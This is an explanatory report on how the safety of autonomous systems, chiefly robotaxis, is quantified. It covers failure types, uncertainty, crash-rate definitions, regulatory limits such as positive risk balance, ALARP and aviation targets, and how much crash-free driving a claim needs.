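# Quantifying the safety of complex autonomous systems: methods and unsolved problems

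## What a safety figure means, and why complexity makes it hard to obtain

Quantitative safety assessment means estimating how often a technical system will harm people and judging how well the evidence supports that estimate. Assessors need both the estimate and the judgment to decide whether to release a system. Engineers have long made such assessments for aircraft, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and railways. Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, drones, underwater vehicles and mobile robots are harder to assess because they choose their own actions in surroundings that nobody controls.

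On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless road vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. Neither phrase contains a number, so an assessor who wants to check either one against crash data has to supply one.

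### The basic terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Both definitions come from IEC 61511, a standard for safety systems in process plants, and appear in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*. An older definition makes risk a single quantity, the expected severity of harm, which weights the severity of each possible outcome by its probability. Abraham de Moivre introduced this definition in a Royal Society paper of 1711, according to the book chapter *Definitions and Terminology*. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after engineers and operators have applied all their safety measures.

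A failure is an event in which the system does not do what safety requires. The failure rate is how often the event of concern happens per mile, per hour or per decision. Anyone who quotes a failure rate has to name the event, because braking too late, colliding, and colliding hard enough to seriously injure someone happen at very different rates.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which the developers intend a vehicle to work. The operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. Two cities can be inside the same design domain but have different profiles, because one has more cyclists, more rain and more double-parked vans. The same car with the same software can therefore crash more often in one city than in the other.

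Developers present their evidence in a safety case. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. A failure rate is usually one part of this argument.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a year, and its operator claims fewer than one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles. If the true rate were exactly one, the fleet would still, by chance, have no such crash in more than a third of years and two or more in about a quarter. This chance variation, called aleatoric uncertainty, would remain even if the assessor knew the true rate. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the assessor doesn't know it. A year without a serious-injury crash is compatible with many true rates, and even a fleet with twice the claimed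 limit would have such a year about one time in seven. More driving or a better understanding of the car can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but not the role of chance in a particular year.

### From interlockings to driving

Engineers developed most of the established methods for simpler safety functions. A reactor trip system shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measured quantity such as pressure or temperature crosses a set limit. A railway interlocking prevents a signaller from giving two trains conflicting routes. Engineers can write down nearly everything such a function has to do, because the inputs are few and the right response to each is clear. They can still make design mistakes, but they can check the design against a definite specification, and they have records of how often relays, valves and sensors wear out.

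Removing the human operator does not by itself make a system unsafe. McDermid and colleagues point to London's Docklands Light Railway, which has driverless trains and belongs to a class of systems with a good safety record. Physical barriers control access to its tracks, and a signalling system controls the traffic. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) would not call a system autonomous when its conditions are that strictly controlled. Their example is the assembly-plant robot, which they class as automated because engineers can predict all aspects of its behaviour, including its decisions.

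By contrast, a self-driving car repeats a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, which is how McDermid and colleagues describe autonomous systems in general. Sensors measure properties of the surroundings, and software derives more abstract properties from the measurements. Even a simple derivation takes some care. An aircraft can measure air pressure directly, but its software has to correct for temperature and weather to turn pressure into altitude. A car's software has to derive far more, such as whether a patch of pixels is a person and whether that person is about to cross the road. The measured and derived properties together form a world model, which the planning software uses to choose the next manoeuvre.

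An autonomous system can cause an accident even when no part of it has broken. In an invented example, a self-driving car is travelling along a shopping street at 25 miles an hour. Ahead, two fitters lift a tall sheet of plasterboard out of a parked van and start to carry it across the road. The board hides all but their shoes from the car. The cameras produce a sharp image, and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, produces an accurate outline. But the recognition software was trained on many pedestrians and hardly any who were carrying plasterboard, so it labels the shape as part of the van. The prediction software assigns parked vans a speed of zero, the planning software picks a path that would be safe beside a parked van, and the car hits the fitters. The brakes, computers and sensors all worked to specification, and the programs ran as their developers wrote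 them.

Road-vehicle engineers have a separate standard for harm of this kind. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, explain that the older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic components, while ISO 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". In ISO 21448's terms, the software's weakness at recognising people behind large objects is a functional insufficiency, and the plasterboard is a triggering condition that exposes it.

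A worn relay fails at a random moment, whereas the fitters' accident is what the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, calls a systematic failure. Such failures stem from software bugs, design errors or imperfect machine learning, and happen with high probability in specific situations. The randomness lies mostly in how often those situations arise. To estimate how much this kind of accident adds to the crash rate, an assessor must first think of people carrying plasterboard across roads, then find out how often they do it and how often the car gets it wrong when they do.

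### Where the difficulty comes from

Nobody can list everything an autonomous vehicle will encounter on a street. Engineers often check a system against a model of its surroundings, but as Leahy and colleagues observe, they cannot model aspects they do not know about. The problem gets worse when an operator moves the system to a setting its designers did not have in mind, when the surroundings change over time, and when the system's own presence changes them. Under ISO 21448, developers search for triggering conditions, address each one they find by redesigning the system or restricting where the car may drive, and argue that the conditions they have not found are rare enough. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for "rare enough", and they expect some unknown conditions to remain in any complex system. Developers can easily foresee that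 poor light will impair a camera, but it is nearly impossible to foresee a combination of several outside circumstances with a particular internal state of the software.

The goal of the system is also only partly defined. In McDermid and colleagues' example, a person asked to drive from York to London fills in the details along the way. For a machine, developers have to settle those details beforehand or leave them to software that lacks a human's grasp of the context. Leahy and colleagues make the same point about "reasonable" behaviour, which people recognise easily but struggle to write down as requirements. Citing a 2023 press report on a crash of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco, McDermid and colleagues note that automated vehicles do not always follow even the seemingly simple rule of giving way to emergency vehicles. In early 2023, Burton and McDermid listed reactions to emergency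 vehicles among the matters on which the standards still needed more specific guidance.

Machine learning removes part of the specification that remained. Developers who train a pedestrian detector show it examples and never write down what a pedestrian looks like. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports on a week of discussions among safety engineers and researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in April 2024. It explains why this matters. For conventional hardware and software, engineers have fault models, which are validated accounts of how such systems fail. These rest on physical law for hardware and on logic for software, and engineers use them to work out what to test. No comparable theory existed for learned models. Without one, a tester can collect any number of correct answers and still have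 little basis for predicting which untested inputs will produce wrong ones.

The same seminar called the phrase "safety metric for ML" a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. A detector that misses a pedestrian for a twentieth of a second may do no harm, while another with the same overall error rate may do a great deal of harm if all its errors involve people in wheelchairs.

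Strigini describes a car as moving through a society of cars, pedestrians, cyclists and horses, many of which learn. Pedestrians who discover that driverless cars always stop may begin to step out in front of them, and a crash rate measured before that change would no longer be accurate. Where a human driver remains as the last safeguard, Strigini expects the driver's behaviour to change too, probably for the worse. Even without such changes, an attentive driver's contribution to safety is harder to measure than an inanimate part's. Strigini sets these problems aside, along with deliberate attacks on the vehicle's computers, arguing that simpler problems should be solved first. That is a sensible way to make progress on the mathematics, but regulators still have to deal with the problems it leaves out.

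Manufacturers also keep changing the system. A car that has driven for a long time without an accident and then receives an upgrade meant to make it safer is, strictly speaking, a new car. Strigini finds it absurd to disregard the earlier driving as evidence, but asks how much it should count, which is much harder to answer. The Dagstuhl participants noted a related difficulty, that a manufacturer may argue a crash should not count because the next software build has fixed its cause.

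Finally, the accidents that matter most are too rare to count in any reasonable time. Strigini's reference rate is one death per 100 million miles, roughly that of average human drivers. A car that has driven a million miles without killing anyone might meet that standard or might be ten times worse, and its record so far gives little evidence of which is true.

### How complexity becomes uncertainty

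Burton and McDermid call a system complex when it shows behaviour that nobody could predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. In automated driving, this complexity has three sources: the surroundings, the system together with the machines and people it interacts with, and the transfer of decisions from a person to a machine that does not understand the context as a person would. The result is what they call a semantic gap, a mismatch between what people want from the system, much of it implicit and ambiguous, and what engineers have specified.

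The account then describes three kinds of uncertainty, all present in the plasterboard accident. Specification uncertainty is doubt about what safe behaviour would be, or about whether the description of the design domain is complete. Perhaps nobody had stated how much room a car should leave beside an open van with people working around it. Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the components will perform, such as whether the recognition software would have given a different label had the board been tilted a few degrees. Assurance uncertainty is doubt about the safety argument. The developers may have argued in good faith, but wrongly, that their tests covered enough kinds of pedestrian. One kind of uncertainty can also add to another. If engineers cannot measure a component's performance precisely, the argument that relies on the measurement is weaker. If they have misjudged what safe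 behaviour is, even a flawless argument can support the wrong claim.

Burton and McDermid also sort uncertainty by how fully anyone can express it, a distinction that matters more for a safety figure. Statistical uncertainty can be expressed as a probability distribution. Under scenario uncertainty, an analyst can describe a plausible situation but has no data on how likely it is. Ontological uncertainty, the "unknown unknowns", is ignorance that developers don't know they have and their methods don't reveal. A crash rate with an error band expresses only statistical uncertainty. The band can be narrow even when most of the real doubt concerns situations that nobody has assigned a probability to or even imagined.

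They therefore say that single measures, such as accidents over time, "lose relevance" for complex systems, for several reasons. It is hard to show with enough confidence that a system meets the target. Conditions within a design domain vary so much that results from one part of it are a poor guide to another, and different situations may need different limits. The system and its environment also change, so past data become an unreliable guide to future risk. They propose adding other indicators that engineers can predict during design and then observe in operation.

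Strigini starts from the opposite worry, that many engineers scoff at requests for numbers because they know how hard it is to get them right, and would rather put the effort into hazard analysis, good design and testing. Strigini answers that this effort is necessary, but that some requirements are quantitative regardless, such as "improve road safety" or a limit on extra deaths per year. Somebody has to check on a rational basis whether the effort has achieved them. This seems right, and the 2026 regulation strengthens the point, because a comparison with a competent human driver is essentially a comparison of how often things go wrong. Burton and McDermid do not dispute it. They ask for target values with a stated statistical confidence, refined as observations come in, and object to treating a crash rate alone as the whole safety argument.

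They report that in 2023 there were no agreed criteria for how complex a driving task is, only comparisons: warning a driver about speed limits is clearly easier to assure than recognising pedestrians in a city. The usual hazard analysis methods did not represent uncertainty. Nobody had worked out which measurements would warn of rising risk before accidents happened, and engineers, ethicists and regulators had no common definition of acceptable risk. The Dagstuhl seminar, to which Burton contributed, found much the same a year later. Participants noted that ISO 21448 still left open how safe is safe enough, and they called for methods of inferring a vehicle's safety from the performance of its learned components. The 2026 regulation fills part of the gap with audited safety management, a shared validation method and compulsory monitoring after release.

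### Two ways to a figure

Strigini places the usual ways of predicting risk between two extremes. In the "clear box" approach, an analyst predicts risk from how often each component fails, how the components connect, and how the failures combine into an accident. In the "black box" approach, the operator runs the whole system and counts what happens.

Engineers assess conventional systems by working from the parts. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Checking this directly would mean driving an unverified system on real roads for a long time. Engineers therefore derive from the requirement how reliable the sensors, the actuators and the control system must each be to meet it together. Leahy and colleagues think the method will have to evolve to handle software that interprets scenes and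 makes plans. Strigini considers it excellent for improving a design but not very trustworthy for predicting a complex system's accident rate, because it requires accurate knowledge of too many things.

The benefit of redundancy, the use of several safeguards against one danger, is hard to quantify. Adding a radar with its own processing to the car in the shopping street would very likely help, but how much depends on whether the radar software fails in the same situations as the camera software. It may well do so if its developers tuned it to ignore objects close to parked vehicles. According to Strigini, an analyst typically does not know which situations cause each subsystem to fail, how far those sets of situations overlap, or how often the overlapping ones occur on the road. A figure that assumes the two subsystems fail independently could therefore be far too optimistic.

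Counting accidents avoids all of this. If people carry plasterboard across the road often enough to matter, the resulting accidents will eventually appear in the record, even if nobody anticipated them. But the record accumulates slowly. The invented fleet will have about one serious-injury crash a year if it only just meets its claim, and no manufacturer can afford to drive hundreds of millions of miles before selling a car. Counting also requires monitoring that catches every relevant event. And on its own, a count predicts next year's accidents only if the car, the streets and the people on them stay roughly the same.

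In practice developers need both black-box and white-box (also called clear-box) measures, and the Dagstuhl participants named combining them as an open research problem. One of their proposals was to take the claims of a strong safety case as the starting belief and update it with data from the road. They noted that this is difficult because the quantities operators monitor are often correlated, and an analyst who treats them as independent will count the same favorable evidence twice.

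An assessor therefore has to start by defining the claim's event, conditions and limit, because no amount of driving can support a claim that leaves them open. The next step is to work out how much driving the claim would need. This is usually more than anyone has done, so the assessor also has to decide how much weight to give the evidence from design and testing. Once a fleet is on the road, the assessor can compare its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. For accidents too rare to appear in that comparison, the assessor has to rely on simulation and component analysis. The assessor then judges the safety case as a whole, and has to revisit that judgement whenever the software, the roads or the behaviour of the people on them changes.

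## Stating the claim: what is counted, in which conditions and against which limit

Two honest assessors could count the same year of driving differently when checking a claim of "fewer than one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles". One might include a passenger who breaks a hip when the car brakes hard without hitting anything. The other might exclude every crash that the police blamed on someone else. To prevent this, the operator has to define exactly which events count towards the claimed rate.

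Suppose the invented fleet is a robotaxi service in one city. It drives 10 million miles a year on streets with speed limits up to 40 miles an hour, by day and night, in dry weather and rain but not in snow. The operator counts a serious-injury crash whenever a collision or an emergency manoeuvre involving one of its cars leaves somebody dead or in hospital overnight, regardless of who was to blame or whether the victim was in the robotaxi, in another vehicle or on foot. The claimed limit applies to the average over all the fleet's driving. Almost every part of this definition could have been different, and some of the alternatives would make the claim easier to support but less informative to the public.

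### The event

Deaths are the easiest event to define. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counts them in its drone guidance, *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), because authorities know what a fatal injury is and hardly any go unreported. But deaths are rare. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the rate at about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. At the American rate, the example fleet would have about one death in seven years. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman think even the whole robotaxi industry still needs hundreds of millions more miles of driving to know whether its cars save lives.

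Developers can gather evidence on injuries and property damage much sooner because crashes that cause them are more common. But they then have to infer the risk of severe crashes from minor ones, and that inference can be wrong. Koopman and Widen give an example that earlier minor crashes would not have predicted, in which a defective software update causes a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it.

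Injury counts leave out the problems a car causes without hitting anyone. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) collects cases from American streets. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis got in their way, and the fire department later raised the figure to 74. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle the situation, which lowered its risk of a crash but delayed the fire crew. Nobody has shown definitively that any of these incidents harmed a person. Other robotaxis dragged downed power lines along a street, drove into wet concrete, or stopped together when a concert overloaded the phone network.

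Counting rule violations catches some of this, and violations are frequent enough to give quick results. But in a bare total, crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van counts the same as running a red light at a school crossing.

Standards differ on what counts as harm. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury to people, whereas UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also includes injury to animals and damage to property or the environment.

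Operators often prefer to count only the crashes they caused. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that is rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The driver behind is blamed each time, so the fleet has no at-fault crashes on its record. Koopman and Widen want operators to beat human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

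### Miles, hours, trips or decisions

A crash count means little unless we also know how much driving it covers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, complain that public American crash reports lack exposure figures such as miles driven.

The unit of exposure can make the same claim sound very different. If the example fleet averages 20 miles an hour, it drives 500,000 hours a year, and its limit is one serious-injury crash per 500,000 hours. If the average trip is four miles, the limit is one crash per 2.5 million trips. If the planning software chooses a path ten times a second, the limit is one crash per 18 billion decisions. The figure per decision sounds the most impressive but is the least useful, because two decisions a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same decision, and the developer could double the count by running the planner twice as fast.

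The choice between miles and hours matters most when the kind of driving changes. Traffic jams add many hours and few miles, so they make a system look safer per hour, while long motorway runs make it look safer per mile. Aviation authorities usually count deaths per flight hour or per take-off. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because the time people spend exposed to a risk relates best to their lives.

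Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues for measuring harm per head of population. Cheap robotaxis may lead people to travel more, and may draw passengers from buses and trains, which are safer. If the crash rate per mile fell by 10 percent while people travelled 20 percent further by car, crashes would rise by 8 percent. A city government should worry about that rise, but harm per head is a poor basis for judging a single operator, because the operator has little control over how many people take the bus and the extra trips presumably benefit the people who make them.

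### The conditions and the people

Human drivers in Pennsylvania die about five times as often per mile on the state's most dangerous type of road as on its turnpike, according to Koopman and Widen. An operator whose safety claim doesn't specify the roads can therefore meet a limit by choosing safer ones. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that European Union Regulation 2022/1426, on driverless vehicles, ties the acceptance criteria to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to operate, but that United Nations Regulation 157, on cars that can still hand control back to a driver, does not.

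An average rate can mislead even when the claim names the domain. Suppose the example fleet has 0.5 serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles by day and 5 by night, and does a tenth of its driving at night. Its overall rate is 0.95, so it meets its claim even though its crash rate is ten times as high at night as by day. If the operator then doubles the night share to a fifth, the overall rate rises to 1.4 and the claim becomes false.

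Koopman and Widen point out that classical safety engineering usually relied on a human operator to keep the vehicle inside its domain, such as a pilot who decides not to fly into a storm. A driverless car has to detect the first snow by itself and respond reasonably safely. A serious-injury crash in that unexpected snow should therefore count against the example fleet.

Regulators differ on whose injuries they count. The UN and EU road regulations cover occupants and other road users together. EASA's drone targets cover only people not involved in the flight, because those involved are expected to give informed consent. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for airliners, the US aviation regulator FAA asks manufacturers to consider ground crew as well as occupants where relevant. The operator of the example fleet counts everyone, which shows the total harm but can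 hide a rise in pedestrian injuries if passenger injuries fall.

### Where the limit comes from

The most popular limit for automated driving is a comparison with human drivers. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry ruled that licensing automated vehicles was not justifiable unless it was expected to produce "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks. Koopman and Widen report that the German car industry in particular has since used it as a guide. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually take the term to mean a lower death rate, and recommends considering injuries and local conditions too.

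The principle is easy to explain, but it doesn't specify which human drivers to compare with. Under UN Regulation 157 and its EU counterpart, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard. Ordinary crash statistics, however, include drunk and exhausted drivers. Suppose human drivers in the example fleet's city average two serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles, and careful drivers average one. A fleet just inside its claimed limit would then be about twice as safe as the average driver, but no safer than a careful one.

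Nolte and colleagues found Germany's rules for automated vehicles contradictory. One clause permits no significant danger beyond the general risk typical of local traffic, while another requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A further provision requires officials to revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, this would ban automated vehicles, because nobody can rule out every hazard of a moving car.

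There is also no agreement on how much safer than a human driver an autonomous vehicle must be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that it would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. The difference in safety between Pennsylvania's best and worst roads is at least as large as the lower figure, so a comparison that ignores differences between roads could create or erase that entire margin.

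British regulators favour a different principle, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, and requires an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an extra radar would cost the example fleet $1 million a year and prevent one serious-injury crash every five years. To leave it out, the operator would have to show that $5 million per crash avoided is grossly disproportionate, even if the fleet already met its limit. ALARP keeps pressure on operators to improve, but a dangerous system could still pass if no affordable precaution would help, so British regulators also set an upper bound on tolerable risk.

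*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists further principles from other industries. GAMAB, from French railways, requires a new system to be generally at least as good as the one it replaces. For cars, this is close to positive risk balance. Minimum endogenous mortality starts from the death rate of older children, the age group least likely to die, which is about 2 in 10,000 a year. Under the European railway standard EN 50126, a new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year.

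This limit depends on how many people share the risk, so it gives odd results for a small fleet. In a city of a million people, the example fleet could cause ten deaths a year and still meet the limit if the risk were evenly spread. That is one death per million miles, more than seventy times the American rate. But if automated cars did all American driving, they would have to cut the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths to about a twelfth to meet the same limit.

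American vehicle regulators mostly work without a numerical limit. They look for an unreasonable risk, which in practice means a specific defect they can link to a pattern of crashes, and require the manufacturer to fix it. Koopman objects that the most dangerous car on the market can pass this test if nobody can identify a specific defect in it.

### Fixed targets for aircraft and drones

Aviation has had numerical targets for decades. The best known, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains it, starts from the aim of fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of a large aircraft's systems together. If about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The training company Sassofia (2024) reports that European guidance sets the same upper limit for catastrophic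 failures and uses it to define "extremely improbable". Sassofia also gives the definition in words, as a failure that should not be expected in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

The arithmetic depends on the assumed number of failure conditions, 100. An aircraft type with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. One failure condition at its limit has about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that time. A hundred at the limit would cause about nine accidents. Meeting each target is therefore much less reassuring if engineers have missed some conditions or let many come close to the limit.

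The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirement because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate a probability. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The situations a car can meet on a city street are also harder to list than the ways a hydraulic pump can fail, so assessors of automated cars will probably need some requirements of this kind.

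The international expert group JARUS published version 2.5 of its Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drones in June 2024, according to the British drone association ARPAS-UK. EASA adopted it in September 2025. The target on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, the target is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly look out for each other, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. JARUS chose these values so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aviation does.

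An operator doesn't have to prove the death rate directly. The drone's size and speed and the number of people below determine a ground risk class, which precautions can reduce. That class and the risk in the air determine how often the operator may lose control of the drone. As a simplified example, if one loss of control in a hundred over a town would kill a bystander, the drone may go out of control at most once in 10,000 hours.

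The ground target for drones counts only bystander deaths, so it isn't directly comparable with the example fleet's limit of two serious-injury crashes per million hours, though the numbers are close. Deaths in ordinary driving are a fairer comparison. At an average of 30 miles an hour, one death per 74 million miles is about 0.4 per million hours, so American driving already causes fewer deaths per hour than the drone target allows. SORA also leaves out privacy, damage to critical infrastructure and, for now, collisions between drones.

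### Dividing the limit into a budget

Engineers can't tell from an overall limit what to build. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose turning the limit into a budget. They had found it difficult to use the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 for automated vehicles. In that analysis, engineers list each hazard in each driving situation and assess how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid an accident.

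An automated car can face a practically endless list of situations, and how often they arise depends on how the car drives. Warg and colleagues describe a fault that halves a car's braking power. A human driver who expects full braking may hit a pedestrian, but an automated car that has detected the fault can slow down and keep its distance, so it hardly ever needs the missing power.

Their method begins with the outcomes. The developer sets up classes of harm, such as light injury, serious injury and death, and gives each a maximum frequency. The next step is to sort every possible incident into types and give each type a frequency budget, which becomes a safety goal for the engineers. The budgets have to satisfy one condition for every class of harm *j*:

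f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j)

Here F(j) is the limit for harm class *j*, and f(j,k) is the frequency of incidents of type *k* that end in that class of harm. This frequency is the budget for type *k* multiplied by the share of its incidents with that outcome.

The example fleet's claim allows ten serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, deaths included. Suppose the operator reserves one of the ten for fatal crashes, leaves nine for the rest, and adds a limit of 100 for light injuries. A first draft of the budget might look like this, with invented shares and each incident counted by its worst injury:

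| Incident type (per 100 million miles) | Budget | Light injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injures a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 mph | 40 | 36 (90%) | 4 (10%) | 0 |
| Injures a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 mph or more | 5 | 2 (40%) | 2.5 (50%) | 0.5 (10%) |
| Injury collision with another vehicle | 40 | 38 (95%) | 1.6 (4%) | 0.4 (1%) |
| Any other event that injures someone | 10 | 9 (90%) | 1 (10%) | 0 |
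| Total | 95 | 85 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Limit | | 100 | 9 | 1 |

The draft fails because 9.1 serious-injury crashes exceed the limit of 9. The operator could remove one serious injury by cutting the budget for slow collisions with pedestrians and cyclists from 40 to 30. Cutting the budget for fast ones from 5 to 3 would also remove one, and would reduce deaths too. The engineers can work out the effect of each cut from the table and choose whichever is easier to achieve.

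The list is complete by definition because it has a row for other events. The two fitters with their plasterboard belong in one of the pedestrian rows even if nobody thought of them. This is an advantage over a list of situations, but the developer still has to show that the car stays within each row's budget, and the unforeseen cases are as hard to find as before. The percentages need evidence too. Warg and colleagues expect to get them from research and national accident databases, which mostly describe human driving. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that such data may not fit automated cars precisely, because they may drive differently.

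The method can include incidents that injure nobody. Warg and colleagues suggest a class for frightening near misses, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 kilometres an hour. They leave the actual limits to society and to the state of the art. They concede that some readers will dislike a document that in effect permits a company to kill and injure a certain number of people per hour of operation. They answer that existing standards already do this, but less openly. That seems right, and people can at least debate a limit that is stated openly.

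They warn that the public would hardly accept a budget that assigned all deaths to children because children were harder to avoid, even if total deaths were low compared with those caused by human drivers. The inequality does not rule out such a budget.

### Whether a good average is enough

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same point with an extreme case. All American cars become automated overnight, and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. By positive risk balance this is a large improvement, yet Koopman doubts that anybody would accept it. In a less extreme version, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple from 7,522, the American total for 2022. Total road deaths would still fall by almost half, and people too poor to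 use robotaxis would bear much of the remaining risk.

An average can also overstate how safely the computer drives. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet in which the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. The fleet still has 10 percent fewer deaths than ordinary cars, entirely because its cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. They call this a risk subsidy, and cite Noah Goodall's finding that early adopters of one automation feature had an 11 percent higher adjusted crash rate when it was on.

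They object on legal grounds that courts judge individual acts rather than average performance. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they see no reason to treat a computer that runs a red light more leniently.

Koopman therefore wants a set of minimum requirements that can't be traded against one another. The fleet must cause no more harm overall than comparable human drivers, and it must not substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group. It must drive defensively, obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to, and avoid behaviour that would make a person lose their licence. The list also covers known defects, industry safety standards and the effect on the transport system as a whole. Once a fleet meets all of these requirements, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

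The main opposing argument is that delay leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared releasing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Their 500 scenarios varied factors such as how fast people buy the cars and how fast the cars improve. Early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under all of them. In two examples from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars released in 2020 at 10 percent safer save 1.1 million lives by 2070, while nearly perfect cars released in 2040 save 580,000. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a self-driving vehicle company, and states that neither he nor the company influenced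 the work.

The result depends on the cars being 10 percent safer on the day of release, and RAND concedes that there is no accepted method of checking this. It also depends on cars improving faster when more of them are on the road. If developers can learn nearly as much from simulation and small fleets, waiting leads to fewer extra deaths.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kalra and Groves argue against demanding near perfection, which Koopman doesn't demand either. Kalra also accepts that a backlash after a bad crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than a moderate delay would, and thinks the right time for release is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The remaining disagreement is over whether to release a car that would save lives overall but kill more cyclists. Anyone who judges by total deaths will want to release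 it. Koopman would not accept the passengers' gain as justification for the cyclists' loss, and crash data can't settle which view is right.

Data can show how much delay each extra requirement adds. Making a car stop at stop signs takes a software change, and testers can check the result before release. Showing that cyclists are no worse off takes far longer. At its limit, the example fleet would have about one serious-injury crash a year. If cyclists are the victims in a tenth of such crashes, the fleet would have to drive for about ten years to have one that injured a cyclist. It would be sensible to require good behaviour at stop signs before release, and to limit the size of the fleet while evidence about cyclists accumulates.

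## How much operating experience a claim needs

The most direct evidence that a fleet's crash rate is below a claimed limit is a long stretch of driving with few or no crashes. The amount of driving needed depends mainly on the limit and on how often the assessor is willing to pass a fleet that exceeds it.

### Driving without a crash

Suppose a fleet crashes at a constant average rate of r per mile, and one crash makes another neither more nor less likely. The number of crashes in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is e^(−rn). If the fleet is at or above its limit, a crash-free test is simply luck, so the assessor wants that chance to be small. Setting it to 1 − C, where C is the statistical confidence, gives the mileage:

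n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 percent confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3. The example fleet's limit is one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles, so it must drive 30 million miles without such a crash, which takes three years. At 99 percent confidence, it must drive 46 million.

Passing a test at 95 percent confidence does not make a claim 95 percent likely to be true. If every fleet tested were slightly worse than its claimed limit, about one in twenty would still pass, and all of their claims would be false. To calculate the probability that a claim is true, an assessor also has to estimate how likely it was before the test.

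An assessor can allow for crashes by adding up the Poisson probabilities of every crash count from zero to the permitted number. A test that permits one crash takes about 47 million miles, and a test that permits two takes about 63 million. But the assessor has to choose the permitted number beforehand. If the operator plans for 30 million miles but extends the test to 47 million after one crash and to 63 million after a second, a fleet whose crash rate is exactly at the limit would pass at one of those three points about 9 percent of the time instead of 5. For this reason, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental, rules out extending a failed test, so the engineers have to start a new one.

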